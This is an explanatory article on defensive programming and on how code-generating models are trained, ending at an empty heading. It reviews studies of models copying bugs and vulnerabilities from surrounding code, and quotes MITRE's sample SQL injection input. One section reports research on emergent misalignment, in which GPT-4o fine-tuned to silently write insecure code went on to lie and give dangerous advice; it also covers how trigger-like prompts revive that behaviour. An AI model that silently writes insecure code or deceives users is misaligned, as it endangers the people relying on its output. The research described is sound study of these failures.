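# Training code-generating models to write defensively and avoid classes of bugs

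## Defensive programming and how code models are trained

Defensive programming means writing code that works correctly, or fails visibly, when inputs or conditions are unexpected. A defensive programmer considers what a function will do if a list is empty, a file is missing, a connection drops or a visitor types database commands into a search box, and makes sure the code handles each case acceptably.

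Language models that write code are trained first to produce likely text and then, in many cases, to produce programs that pass tests. Neither objective directly rewards attention to unusual cases, so researchers have proposed additional training signals: pairs of flawed and corrected programs, harder tests, practice at finding faults, feedback from vulnerability detectors, and machine-checked proofs. How much any of these can achieve depends on why models leave out checks.

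### A one-line function with a fault in it

Take a Python function that should return the last n items of a list:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

The expression in square brackets is a slice, Python's notation for a stretch of a list. A negative start counts from the end, so when n is 3 the slice contains the last three items. The function works for every n from 1 upwards, but when n is 0 it returns the whole list, which *Item 5* of Brett Slatkin's book *Effective Python* lists among the few surprises in slicing. Python's documentation, as quoted by the contributor akira on the language's bug tracker, defines a negative start as the length of the sequence plus that number, but adds that -0 is still 0. When n is 0, the slice therefore starts at the beginning of the list and includes every item.

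Zero is an edge case, a valid but unusual input on which otherwise working code may fail. This failure is also silent. Python raises an error when code asks for a single item beyond the end of a list, but Quansight Labs' guide *Slices* points out that slices never raise this error. A programmer therefore cannot count on a crash to expose a wrong bound. If the list holds a customer's past orders and n is the customer's setting for how many to display, choosing 0 displays all of them.

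The obvious fix, counting from the front with `items[len(items) - n:]`, works when n is 0 but can fail when n is larger than the list. With three items and n equal to 5, the start index is -2, which Python counts from the end, so the function returns two items instead of all three.

| n, for the list a, b, c | `items[-n:]` | `items[len(items) - n:]` | What a caller would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
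| 2 | b, c | b, c | b, c |
| 0 | a, b, c | nothing | nothing |
| 5 | a, b, c | b, c | a, b, c |
| -1 | b, c | nothing | unclear |

A careful version handles the awkward values before it slices:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    if n < 0:
        raise ValueError("n must be 0 or more")
    if n == 0:
        return []
    return items[-n:]
```

The request "return the last n items" determines only the second check, since anyone who reads it can work out that the last zero items are no items. For the first check, raising an error for a negative n exposes a mistake in the calling code, which is usually welcome. But if n is the space left on a page, and that figure sometimes drops below zero, returning an empty list would be better. Quansight Labs similarly concludes that when a slice's bounds may change sign, the right fix may be to raise an error, hold the bound at zero, or change nothing,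 depending on what the programmer wanted.

### Whose job is the check?

Programmers write down such decisions as preconditions. A precondition is what must be true of the inputs for a function to guarantee a correct result, and a postcondition is that result. MIT's course *6.005 — Software Construction* describes the relation as a logical implication, in which the postcondition must hold at the end if the precondition holds at the call. If the precondition does not hold, the function may do anything, including never finishing or returning an arbitrary answer. Whether the one-line version of `last_n` has a bug therefore depends on its documented precondition, which may not exist. If the documentation requires n to be at least 1, the code is correct and a call with 0 is the caller's bug.

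MIT compares a specification to a legal contract, which places demands on both parties. Design by contract, one school of programming, takes the comparison further. Gotshalks (2009) states in lecture slides on the method that the body of a routine must never test the routine's own precondition, and presents defensive programming, where every routine checks its input, as the opposite approach. The objection to defensive programming is that duplicate checks make programs larger and slower, and each one is another place for an error. Contract programmers also care about unexpected conditions. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, defined reliability as correctness and robustness together. The two schools disagree about where the check belongs, so anyone who trains a model to add more checks has taken a side, perhaps without noticing.

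Asking where a value comes from resolves much of the disagreement. Inside a single program, the same team writes the caller and the function, so it can fix a caller that breaks the contract. The team can't fix the source of data from a web form, an uploaded file or another company's server, so that data needs a check at the point of entry. Third Bit's *Now What?*, an outline for a workshop on error handling, recommends validating the presence and type of every required field in such data before use, and failing loudly if the format has changed.

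Third Bit's outline lists several ways a program can respond to a problem it has detected, including stopping, raising an exception (which hands the problem to the caller), trying again, substituting a fallback value, and completing what it can while reporting the rest. Choosing among them requires knowledge of the situation. Retrying makes sense after a database deadlock, in which two operations wait for each other, because the deadlock is temporary, but a duplicate-key error will recur. Using out-of-date product recommendations as a fallback in a shop does little harm, but using an out-of-date bank balance might do a lot. According to the outline, logging an error and carrying on is almost always wrong, because it hides the failure and leaves the program in a corrupted state. Stopping early with a clear message can therefore be more defensive than continuing.

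### Edge cases, error handling and security

Model-written code can lack this care in three ways, and they call for different evidence and different remedies.

Functional edge cases are the simplest bugs. The code runs but returns the wrong answer for a valid input, as `last_n` does for 0, and one well-chosen test exposes the fault.

Error handling is wrong when a program responds badly to a failure that has already happened. Suppose `last_n` first loads the orders from a database, and the programmer wraps that step so that any error produces an empty list. A customer with forty orders sees none whenever the database is down, and neither the customer nor the programmer learns why. This is called a swallowed error, and too much caution can cause it as easily as too little.

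Security weaknesses are faults that an attacker can exploit. The common vocabulary for them is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Each entry describes a type of fault, not a fault in a particular product. *CWE-89* covers SQL injection; SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In MITRE's example, a program builds a query to search the user's own items by name, pasting the name the user types between two quotation marks. If an attacker types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns everybody's items.

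An extra check on the input is a weaker defence against SQL injection than parameterised queries. The surname O'Reilly contains an apostrophe, which is also the character that can make an injection possible, so a filter must either reject real people's names or let the apostrophe through. MITRE recommends parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. Defensive code sometimes uses a different construction instead of an additional condition, and a training signal that counts conditions would miss it.

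MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second. It also ranks the use of a null pointer (a reference to nothing) 13th and improper input validation 18th, so security weaknesses overlap with ordinary edge cases. A forgotten null check may be a nuisance in one program and a vulnerability in another. The practical difference is that an attacker deliberately looks for the input that triggers the bug, which would otherwise turn up only by chance.

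### What each stage of training rewards

A language model generates code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as `return` or `if`. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's internal parameters so that, across very large amounts of public text and code, it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This trains the model to produce code that resembles what people have written, and developers don't run the programs to see whether they work. If most programmers wrote the one-line version of functions like `last_n`, the model is likely to write that version too. And if a coding tool always takes the most probable token, a check that 40% of programmers would write may never appear in its output.

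Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to imitate text, but on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually requests paired with responses that someone considers good. The model learns defensive habits to the extent that the examples contain them.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training makes the better answer more likely than the worse one, usually through direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model therefore learns whatever the judge prefers. If two versions of `last_n` differ only in that one has a line to handle zero, and the judge prefers that version, the model learns specifically to include the line. If a hurried judge prefers the other version because it is shorter, the model learns to leave the line out.

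In reinforcement learning with test-based reward, the model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and those that pass earn reward. A widely used variant, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. Running the code is a large improvement on matching text, but the reward depends only on behavior the tests check. If the tests call `last_n` with 1, 3 and 10, the one-line version and the careful version both pass, and the extra checks earn no additional reward. Adding a test with n equal to 0 would distinguish the two versions. A test with n equal to -1 would be unfair unless the task stated what should happen, because the model would otherwise learn one test author's guess.

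Developers mix and repeat these stages in different ways. They can use each stage to encourage defensive code, given the right examples, judges or tests.

### Why a check goes missing

When model-written code lacks a check that a careful programmer would have included, there are three possible causes.

The model may be unable to work out that `items[-0:]` is the whole list, in which case it would fail even if someone asked it directly what happens at zero. A more capable model, or training that teaches the underlying facts, would fix this.

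The model may be able to write the check but omit it by default. In that case, the check appears when a user asks for it or when the tool samples several answers, but the model's most likely answer leaves it out. Training that shifts probabilities between behaviors the model already has should then work, and may not require much training.

The specification may also have a gap, such as what the code should do with a negative n, that two competent programmers would fill differently. Training cannot supply the missing fact. It could at most teach the model to ask, to state its assumption, or to pick the option that fails visibly.

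For any missing check, the relevant questions are whether the model could have written it, whether different training would have made the model write it unprompted, and whether the request determined what the check should do. The answers can differ between two lines of the same function.

Some direct evidence favours the default. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models from 2024 on 230 Java tasks from real projects and compared the results with the human originals. On average, 43.1% of the generated programs that compiled scored as less robust than the human version. In a manual review of 400 low-scoring programs, about 90% of the problems were missing conditional checks, most often for null values, and 70% arose in the first line, where a programmer would normally check the inputs.

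Li and colleagues next examined the probabilities that the models had assigned to each possible token at 250 places where an `if` should have stood. In 69% of them, `if` ranked third or higher. The models had been close to starting a check, but decoding always took the top-ranked token. When they raised the score of `if` wherever it already ranked in the top three, without retraining, the share of less robust programs from one model, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, fell from 56.5% to 35.7%.

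I would not lean on that drop too heavily, though the reason takes a little unpacking.

 

The robustness score compares the number of distinct conditions in the generated code with the number in the human code. With the study's weighting, it falls below zero exactly when the generated code has fewer, whatever those conditions test, so pushing a model to write `if` more often will almost automatically raise it. With the same adjustment, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B went from 1.97 conditions per program to 5.40, against 2.03 in the human code, while the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. That looks like over-defence, meaning checks beyond what the task calls for. But DeepSeekCoder-6.7B solved slightly more tasks after the adjustment, 47.8% against 45.7%, so at least some of the added conditions were probably useful.

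The ranking of `if` is better evidence, but `if` is also a common way to begin a line of Java, and a high rank shows only that the model was close to writing some condition, not that it would have been the right one. Asking for care did not reliably produce the checks either. When the researchers added instructions to validate inputs and check boundaries, three of the five models they tested wrote more conditions, one wrote the same number and one wrote slightly fewer.

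Gaps in the specification probably account for part of the 43.1% as well. One task in the study asks for a Java method that trims each string in an array and returns the result. The description does not cover a null array. The method could reasonably return null, return an empty array or raise an exception, so a model that omits the null check is leaving out behavior that the description never specified.

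## What models learn from flawed code

A model is usually asked to add a function to a program that already has hundreds, some of them faulty. It predicts each token from whatever part of that program is in its context, so it can omit a check because the surrounding code omits it, as well as because of patterns it learned in training.

Suppose a shop's program already contains three functions like `last_n`, none of which checks its inputs, and the model has to write a fourth. Pretraining taught the model to predict what comes next in files like this one, and a programmer who has skipped a check three times will probably skip it again. As an invented example, say that half of all files come from careful programmers, who check inputs in 80% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who do so in 10%. Before seeing any of a file's code, the best estimate that a function contains a check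 is 45%. After three functions without one, the chance that the programmer is careful falls to about 1%, and the estimate for the next function falls to about 11%. After three functions with checks, the estimate is instead about 80%.

The model's ability is the same in all these cases. It writes worse code when the preceding code is worse because that is the accurate prediction, and a better predictor would match the quality of the surrounding code more closely. Later training can weaken this tendency, but it has to work against what pretraining rewarded.

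### The Codex test

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues looked for this tendency in Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on 159 GB of Python from GitHub. They argued that such a model is better described as "trying" to continue its prompt than as "trying" to help the user. If so, a model given insecure or confused code should produce more of the same, even when it could write something better.

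Their test used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems they had written by hand, each with a description and tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with one subtle bug that gives a wrong answer without raising an error. One function should list the planets between two given planets. It takes a slice from the first planet to the second, which works for Mercury and Uranus. For Earth and Mercury, the slice would have to run backwards, so the function returns nothing, even though the description gives that case as an example.

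The researchers gave the models prompts with three solved problems followed by an unsolved one. The three solutions were either all correct or all subtly buggy. Another version of the prompt had only the unsolved problem. In some prompts, the researchers also used a comment to tell the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. They then ran the models' answers to 158 problems against the tests.

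Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened as the models grew. Adding a comment that asked for correct code narrowed the gap slightly. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. Chen and colleagues plotted these results without stating the rates, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

### From "can" to "does not"

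Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned, which they distinguished from being incompetent. Informally, they call a system misaligned if it is "capable" of doing what people want but "chooses" not to. More precisely, a model that gives answer B when the user would have preferred A is misaligned if it is capable of both giving A and distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. They define "capable" broadly to include anything that a reworded prompt or a little fine-tuning can bring out, reasoning that these methods draw on ability the model already has.

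The results after correct examples support the first condition. Three solved but unrelated problems teach a model very little about the problem it is given, so it must already have had most of the ability to solve it. The second condition has weaker support, because Chen and colleagues assumed without testing that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code.

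They also raised the objection that buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that they disrupt the model and leave it truly unable to write good code after such a prompt. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen bugs that are common there, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos. This reply is sensible but indirect. They could have tested the objection directly with examples that were odd but correct, such as solutions with scrambled variable names, but their conditions included none.

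The widening gap looks like evidence for imitation, since larger models usually handle odd inputs better, but part of it may come from the smaller models' lower starting scores. On plain HumanEval prompts, the Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of problems and the one with 12 billion solved 28.8%, so the smaller model's score had less room to fall.

The extra failures were not caused by an inability to write the code, so different training is a reasonable remedy. However, the test does not show anything like intent, and it does not fully distinguish imitating bad code from being confused by it.

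Much of the case for training models to write defensively rests on examples in which a model writes a better program when given a different prompt. These examples show that the model already had the ability only if the new prompt didn't supply the missing idea. "Write correct code" gives no hint about the bug, so an improvement after it is good evidence that the model can write better code than it does by default. A model that adds a check after being told "Remember that n can be zero" may never have been able to find the problem alone, because the prompt identified it.

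### Completing a function that has already gone wrong

In the Codex test, the bugs were in finished functions, and the model could still write a correct function below them. Programmers who use autocomplete often have a mistake in the function that the tool is completing. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, studied that situation with two families of small models, CodeGen and InCoder. They cut correct HumanEval solutions in two and reversed one operator in the first part, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They kept the altered version only if the whole program then failed a test. They named the resulting 1,896 tasks buggy-HumanEval.

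Their measure was pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves at its first attempt:

| Model | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | No beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

All four models did worse when they started from buggy, half-written code than when they started from scratch. Natural mistakes had a similar effect. In a second set, built from the same person's rejected and accepted entries to the same programming contest, pass@1 fell from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%.

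It would be a mistake to read the whole collapse as imitation, because these models could only append. One of the tasks concerns a bank account, and the function should report whether the balance ever drops below zero:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

The minus sign is the bug because it makes a deposit lower the balance. The program can still be completed correctly, but the remaining code has to undo the mistake by testing whether `balance` is *above* zero. Few programmers would write that test; they would go back and change the sign. When Dinh and colleagues had a second model rewrite either the suspicious line or the finished program, the best pass@1 for each model rose to between 22.5% and 25.2%, still about half the score with a correct beginning.

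The experiment used an earlier generation of tools. Today's coding agents are models that can search a project, edit files and run programs before they answer, so they can repair the line.

### Bugs from memory

A model can also repeat a known bug that appears nowhere in its prompt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects. It gave each model the code that came before the faulty line and compared the model's next line with the buggy original and the later fix. On average, a model's line matched or nearly matched the fix in 151 cases and the bug in 149. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 and the newest of the seven, reproduced the exact fix in 151 cases and the exact bug in 152.

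Guo and colleagues attribute the exact copies to memorised training data. That is plausible, since a public project's history usually contains both versions, but some of these bugs may be the line that most people would write at that point. A second dataset helps separate the two explanations. Its faults date from between October 2021 and September 2023, and the models are less likely to have seen them in training. GPT-4o copied the bug exactly in 6.16% of cases on this dataset, compared with 27.84% on the first. The tasks also differ, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

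The "close" matches are weaker evidence because the researchers compared characters without running the code, and a line can look more like the bug than the fix and still be correct. The headline figure for exact copies is also uncertain. The abstract gives it as 44.44% of all buggy lines, but the counts in the results table come to 415 out of 1,043, or about 40%.

### Agents and the code around them

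More recent experiments have tested the influence of nearby code with better controls. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied commented-out code, which a programmer has turned into a comment so that it doesn't run. They collected 1,000 Python files in which a scanner had found a defect, removed the faulty lines, and put them back nearby as a comment. Two programming assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, then filled the gap using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

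When the commented-out code was faulty, the assistants produced more defects than they did with no comment or with a random piece of commented-out code, and the defect rate reached 58.17% in the worst case. Clutter alone therefore doesn't explain the rise. The Codex test had no such comparison. Neither deleting the second half of the faulty code nor tagging the code as vulnerable prevented the increase, and an explicit instruction to ignore the commented code reduced defects by at most 21.84%. The defects included more than security vulnerabilities, which made up 207 of the 1,000 cases. Another 340 concerned maintainability, such as code that is hard to change later.

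*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest current counterpart to the Codex test, run on agents built from five recent models. The researchers chose 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where programmers had once left a memory-safety bug, a fault that lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. They removed the code at each place and described what it should do without mentioning the danger. Each project also contained similar code elsewhere, which had the protective check in one version of the task and lacked it in the other. The agent's assignment was the same in both versions.

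All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code lacked the check. The share of completions that compiled and withstood a known attack fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and by 25 to 49 points for individual agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The researchers did not test whether the new code otherwise worked, so a few of the completions counted as secure may have been wrong in harmless ways.

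The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need to read the surrounding code. In 96 other tasks, three of the agents wrote a new web application in a folder that already held finished, unrelated ones. On average, the share of new applications that were correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 when they were secure.

In the invented example of careful and careless programmers, any sign of carelessness lowers the expected quality of the next function. But in these web tasks, when Sun and colleagues used neighbours whose security flaws could not occur in the new application, they found only small changes in no consistent direction. Current agents seem to copy particular patterns that fit the task, rather than becoming generally sloppy because the project is. That is a more limited fault than Chen and colleagues predicted,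 and probably easier to train against.

The evidence about ability is also better than it was in 2021. A secure neighbour shows the agent which check to write, so the 91% may overstate what GPT-5.6 Sol would have managed unaided. But one general sentence about following security best practices, which named no bug, raised its score among insecure neighbours from 42% to 68%. Sun and colleagues then had three agents each review their own vulnerable completions for bugs, and the agents identified the specific flaw in 64.2% to 75.8% of cases. They had seldom mentioned the flaw unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern about it in the final message of 11.8% of its vulnerable completions, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

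When the researchers instead asked the agents to explain their choices, the agents cited the example of similar code in about three quarters of cases. Models' explanations of their own choices can be inaccurate, but these are consistent with the experiment, in which only the similar code had changed.

Copying the surrounding code can be reasonable. If every similar function in a project omits a bounds check, that may be evidence that the caller guarantees the length. To account for this, Sun and colleagues confirmed that each project contained the information needed to see that the check was necessary. They did not measure how often human programmers copy the omission under the same conditions, and their sample was small, with 20 tasks about one family of bugs. Still, the result is hard to attribute to ignorance, because the same agent can name the flaw a moment later.

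Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. Telling the agents to match the project's style widened the gap to 39 to 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs from existing code, or reminding them about security, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the agents apparently relied less on all existing code instead of avoiding only the flawed parts.

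### Insecure code and harm outside programming

Fine-tuning on flawed code can affect a model's behavior well beyond code. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary Python requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored, the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of cases, and in 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

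Betley's team trained two further sets of models as controls. One set was trained on the same requests with secure answers and showed no broad misalignment, which rules out fine-tuning on code as the cause. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but to requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code was not enough by itself to cause the misalignment. The team suggested that the difference lies in what the answers imply about the assistant, because giving someone flawed code without telling them looks malicious, unless they asked for the flaw, in which case it is helpful.

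Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on the second control could also give misaligned answers. When the test questions were framed as preparation for a class, as in the training data, GPT-4.1 models trained on the legitimate requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The researchers also tested several ways of preventing the problem. The most obvious was to dilute the insecure code, since a real training set would contain mostly harmless material. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt also included an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string, which made it look a little like the training data, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. Some misalignment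 remained in models trained on as little as 5% insecure code.

Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code was more effective than mixing them in. With 10,000 such examples, misaligned answers under the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, far below the rates from mixing. The untouched model gave none, so the later training did not remove the effect completely.

A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure training example, so that the model associates the bad code with the instruction. Models trained this way behaved well when given no instruction, but some harmless instructions, including "You are a direct, honest assistant", brought the misalignment back.

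All of these findings come from small-scale fine-tuning on chosen answers. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning. In their experiments, training on a model's own outputs and including its written reasoning, both common in reinforcement learning, reduced the hidden misalignment.

### Flawed examples in training data

The danger in these results comes from presenting a flawed program, without comment, as a good answer to an ordinary request, so developers need not keep flawed programs out of training altogether. They can use a flawed program as the question and its corrected version as the answer, which trains the model to make the correction.

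Chen and colleagues suggested another use for bad code. Developers would label the training data by quality and give the model the "high quality" label when people use it, so that it imitates the better code. The work on triggers suggests a weakness in that plan, because the low-quality behaviour stays in the model, and a prompt that resembles the low-quality label, as a messy project might, could bring it out.

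A developer who tests a coding model only with general conversation could miss misalignment that appears when prompts look like code, and the model's users routinely send such prompts.

The emergent misalignment experiments show much less about ordinary bugs. Their training sets included security holes, poisoned recipes and deliberately false trivia answers, but not off-by-one errors or unhandled empty lists. Every answer in the insecure-code set also contained a vulnerability, whereas accidental bugs in real code are scattered among correct functions and are better explained by carelessness than malice. If Betley and colleagues' explanation is right, a model trained on such code should become careless but not hostile. It is harder to predict what a model would learn if every answer lacked the same necessary check, because this is the kind of flaw people make by accident, but it would appear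 as regularly as a deliberate one.

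## Missing edge cases and wrong error handling in generated code

Models also omit checks when nothing in the prompt misleads them. Researchers have measured this by reading generated programs that failed their tests and by comparing generated programs with human-written ones. The two methods give very different numbers, mostly because they count different things.

### Sorting failed programs by hand

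Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, classified the mistakes that Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, three models from 2021 and 2022, made when writing Python functions. The functions came from CoderEval, a benchmark built from real open-source projects. The researchers excluded functions that depend on the rest of their project, because even a human who had never seen the project would struggle to write them. Of the remaining attempts, 1,997 had failed their tests, and the researchers sampled 333 of these.

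Two researchers labelled each program independently, adding categories as they went, and a third settled disagreements. Before any discussion, the first two agreed on 258 of the 333 programs. The most common of the ten final categories was misinterpretation (20.77%), where the code does something other than what the request describes. Missing corner cases (15.27%), where the code fails only on some unusual input, came second.

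One of their examples is a function that should check whether a given host is the computer it is running on. Codex wrote this:

```python
return host in ['localhost', '127.0.0.1', '::1']
```

The human version also accepts the computer's own network name, which it looks up in several ways. Codex's version doesn't, so it fails when someone passes that name. The human list is also incomplete, since it lacks `::1`, the address a computer uses for itself in the newer IPv6 system. The request doesn't specify which names count, so the label "missing corner case" partly reflects a difference between two reasonable guesses.

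The 15.27% figure must be a share of all labels, although Tambon and colleagues present it as a share of buggy programs, because the ten shares add up to 100% even though 38% of the programs have more than one label. This implies that about 75 of the 333 programs, or between 22% and 23%, had a missing corner case.

The share also varied widely among the models. Missing corner cases made up 5.58% of the labels for CodeGen, 19.86% for PanGu-Coder and 23.53% for Codex, the strongest of the three. They were the largest category for Codex. A stronger model can have a larger share without missing more edge cases, because it makes fewer errors of other kinds. Suppose one model fails on 80 of 100 tasks and another fails on 20, and each has five failures caused only by an edge case. Edge cases then account for about 6% of the weaker model's failures and 25% of the stronger one's. A program can get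 the label only if it already handles ordinary inputs, so a model that often misreads the task or stops halfway through a function produces fewer programs that could get it.

The same problem affects comparisons between studies. The Java study by Li and colleagues used the other half of CoderEval and found that 43.1% of generated programs were less robust than the human versions. In programs with fewer conditions than the human version, about 90% of the problems it found were missing conditional checks, whether or not any test exposed them. That share is six times the Python figure for missing corner cases, but Tambon and colleagues started from programs that had failed a test, including programs that had no body or called functions that don't exist.

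### Comparing conditions with a human's

Li and colleagues compared programs by breaking every `if` and loop into its smallest conditions, such as `x > 5`. If a program set `len` to an array's length and then tested `len > 0`, they treated this as a test of the array's length, so that a programmer's choice of variables would not affect the result. They also used rules to match conditions that mean the same thing, such as `len > 0` and `len >= 1`.

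The human programs had about two conditions each, while programs from the four models averaged between 1.39 and 1.78. The share of generated programs with fewer conditions than the human version ranged from 33.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 52.3% for the weakest model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was also more robust than the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose share was 45.8%. On average across the four models, 42.9% of programs had the same number of conditions as the human version and 14.1% had more.

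The manual review then separated missing checks from wrong ones. In one case of a missing check, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B wrote a method that takes `str` and `searchStrArray`. The human version first checks for null values and an empty array. The generated version omits these checks and fails its tests, though its main logic is sound.

A wrong check is present but tests the wrong thing. The study's examples include pairs such as `A < B` and `A <= B`, which differ only when the two values are equal, and `len < head` and `len < size`, which compare a length with different limits. In `last_n`, a model might write:

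```python
if n <= 1:
    return []
```

This handles zero correctly, but a customer who asks to see one order gets none. A missing check usually causes trouble only on unusual inputs, but a wrong check can also break the function on common ones.

Wrong checks were rare in the review, but how the researchers chose programs almost guaranteed this. They read only programs with fewer conditions than the human version, so every program they read lacked at least one condition that the human wrote. If a model replaced a correct condition with a wrong one, the number of conditions stayed the same, so they didn't review the program.

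Another of their measurements suggests that wrong checks may be more common than the review implies. The models wrote 67% to 88% as many conditions as the humans did but reproduced, on average, only 42% to 48% of the conditions in each human program, so many of their conditions must have differed from the human ones. Some of these were probably valid parts of another solution, and the matching rules will have missed some equivalent pairs, so the gap is not a count of errors. Still, the gap means that the 90% figure can't show the overall split between missing and wrong checks in generated code.

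The study provides little evidence about how programs handle failures after they occur, because only about 3% of the human programs contained a `try`/`catch` block, which Java uses to run code that may fail and specify what to do if it does. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B used `try`/`catch` in 80% of the places where humans did and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B in 25%, but each figure is based on about five programs.

### Asking for more care

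Li and colleagues tried the easiest remedy for missing checks, which is to ask the model for them, but their instructions had only a modest effect. Where the number of conditions per program rose, it rose by about 0.3, for example from 1.37 to 1.69 for DeepSeekCoder-1.3B. The share of human-written conditions that the models reproduced rose by at most four percentage points. The instructions made no difference for the method that lacked null and empty-array checks.

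The wording may have been part of the cause, since it also included an instruction to avoid throwing exceptions if possible, and throwing one is often the right response to bad input.

Giving the model an `if` to complete worked better than telling it to be careful. Whenever a finished function did not begin with an `if`, the researchers inserted one at the top and had the same model complete the condition, with the rest of the function in view. For DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, the share of human-written conditions that the model reproduced rose from 35% to 43%, compared with 38% when it was told to be careful. But not every function needs a check in its first line, and StarCoder2-7B solved 39.1% of tasks after the insertions, down from 41.7%.

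These were small models from 2024. A more recent experiment found that changing the prompt had a much larger effect, although the task was to predict what code does. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) used CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model sees a short Python function and an input and must state the output. The researchers altered the inputs automatically, ran the code, and collected more than 800 cases in which the new input made the function raise an exception.

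CRUXEval's original prompt asks only for the output value. It doesn't mention exceptions, and both of its worked examples return ordinary values. The researchers also tried two other prompts. One told the model to analyse the type and value of every variable, and the other told it to answer with the exception if the code raises one. The second prompt included an example in which a function tries to access item 4 of a three-item list. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it identified the specific exception raised.

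| Model | Original prompt | Told to track types | Told about exceptions, with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 73.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 15.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 81.9% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.2 could evidently work out most of these failures, but under the original prompt it usually gave an ordinary value instead. The new prompt did indicate that an exception was possible and how to report one, but not which exception a particular input would cause. Always guessing `TypeError`, the most common type, would have been right in about 43% of cases, so guessing alone does not explain the 81% score.

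The original prompt asked for a value, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why GPT-5.2 missed exceptions, since the model could still report them and its accuracy varied by type. Under the same prompt, it correctly predicted 83% of the failures in which code looked up a missing dictionary entry, but only 25% of those in which code went past the end of a list and 5% of those in which code used a value of the wrong type.

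Gemini 3 Pro provides cleaner evidence that a model can have an ability it does not use by default. Its score rose from 49% to 82% when the prompt told it to track types but did not mention exceptions, so the model still had to find the failure itself.

The reminder made one model less accurate on inputs that run normally. When Spiess and colleagues combined the instructions about types and exceptions and tested them on such inputs, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did as well as before or slightly better, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.0%. In about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, GPT-5.2 now predicted an exception that does not occur. A model that makes the same mistake while writing code would add checks for failures that cannot happen.

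GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2% on the benchmark's original inputs, but only from 79.6% to 76.0% on the altered inputs. Renaming the variables in the benchmark's programs while keeping the original prompt lowered accuracy on the original inputs by a similar amount. The model may have partly memorised the benchmark in its published form, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers used each model's default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning, so the comparison between prompts is more reliable than the comparison between models.

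Predicting a failure is also easier than preventing one. In this experiment the researchers chose the input that made the code fail. A model writing `last_n` must itself think of zero as an input, work out what the slice returns, and decide what the function should do instead. High scores on short functions show that current models can usually do the second step, but not whether they would think of the input while writing or choose a sensible response to it.

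### Writing a check when a test describes it

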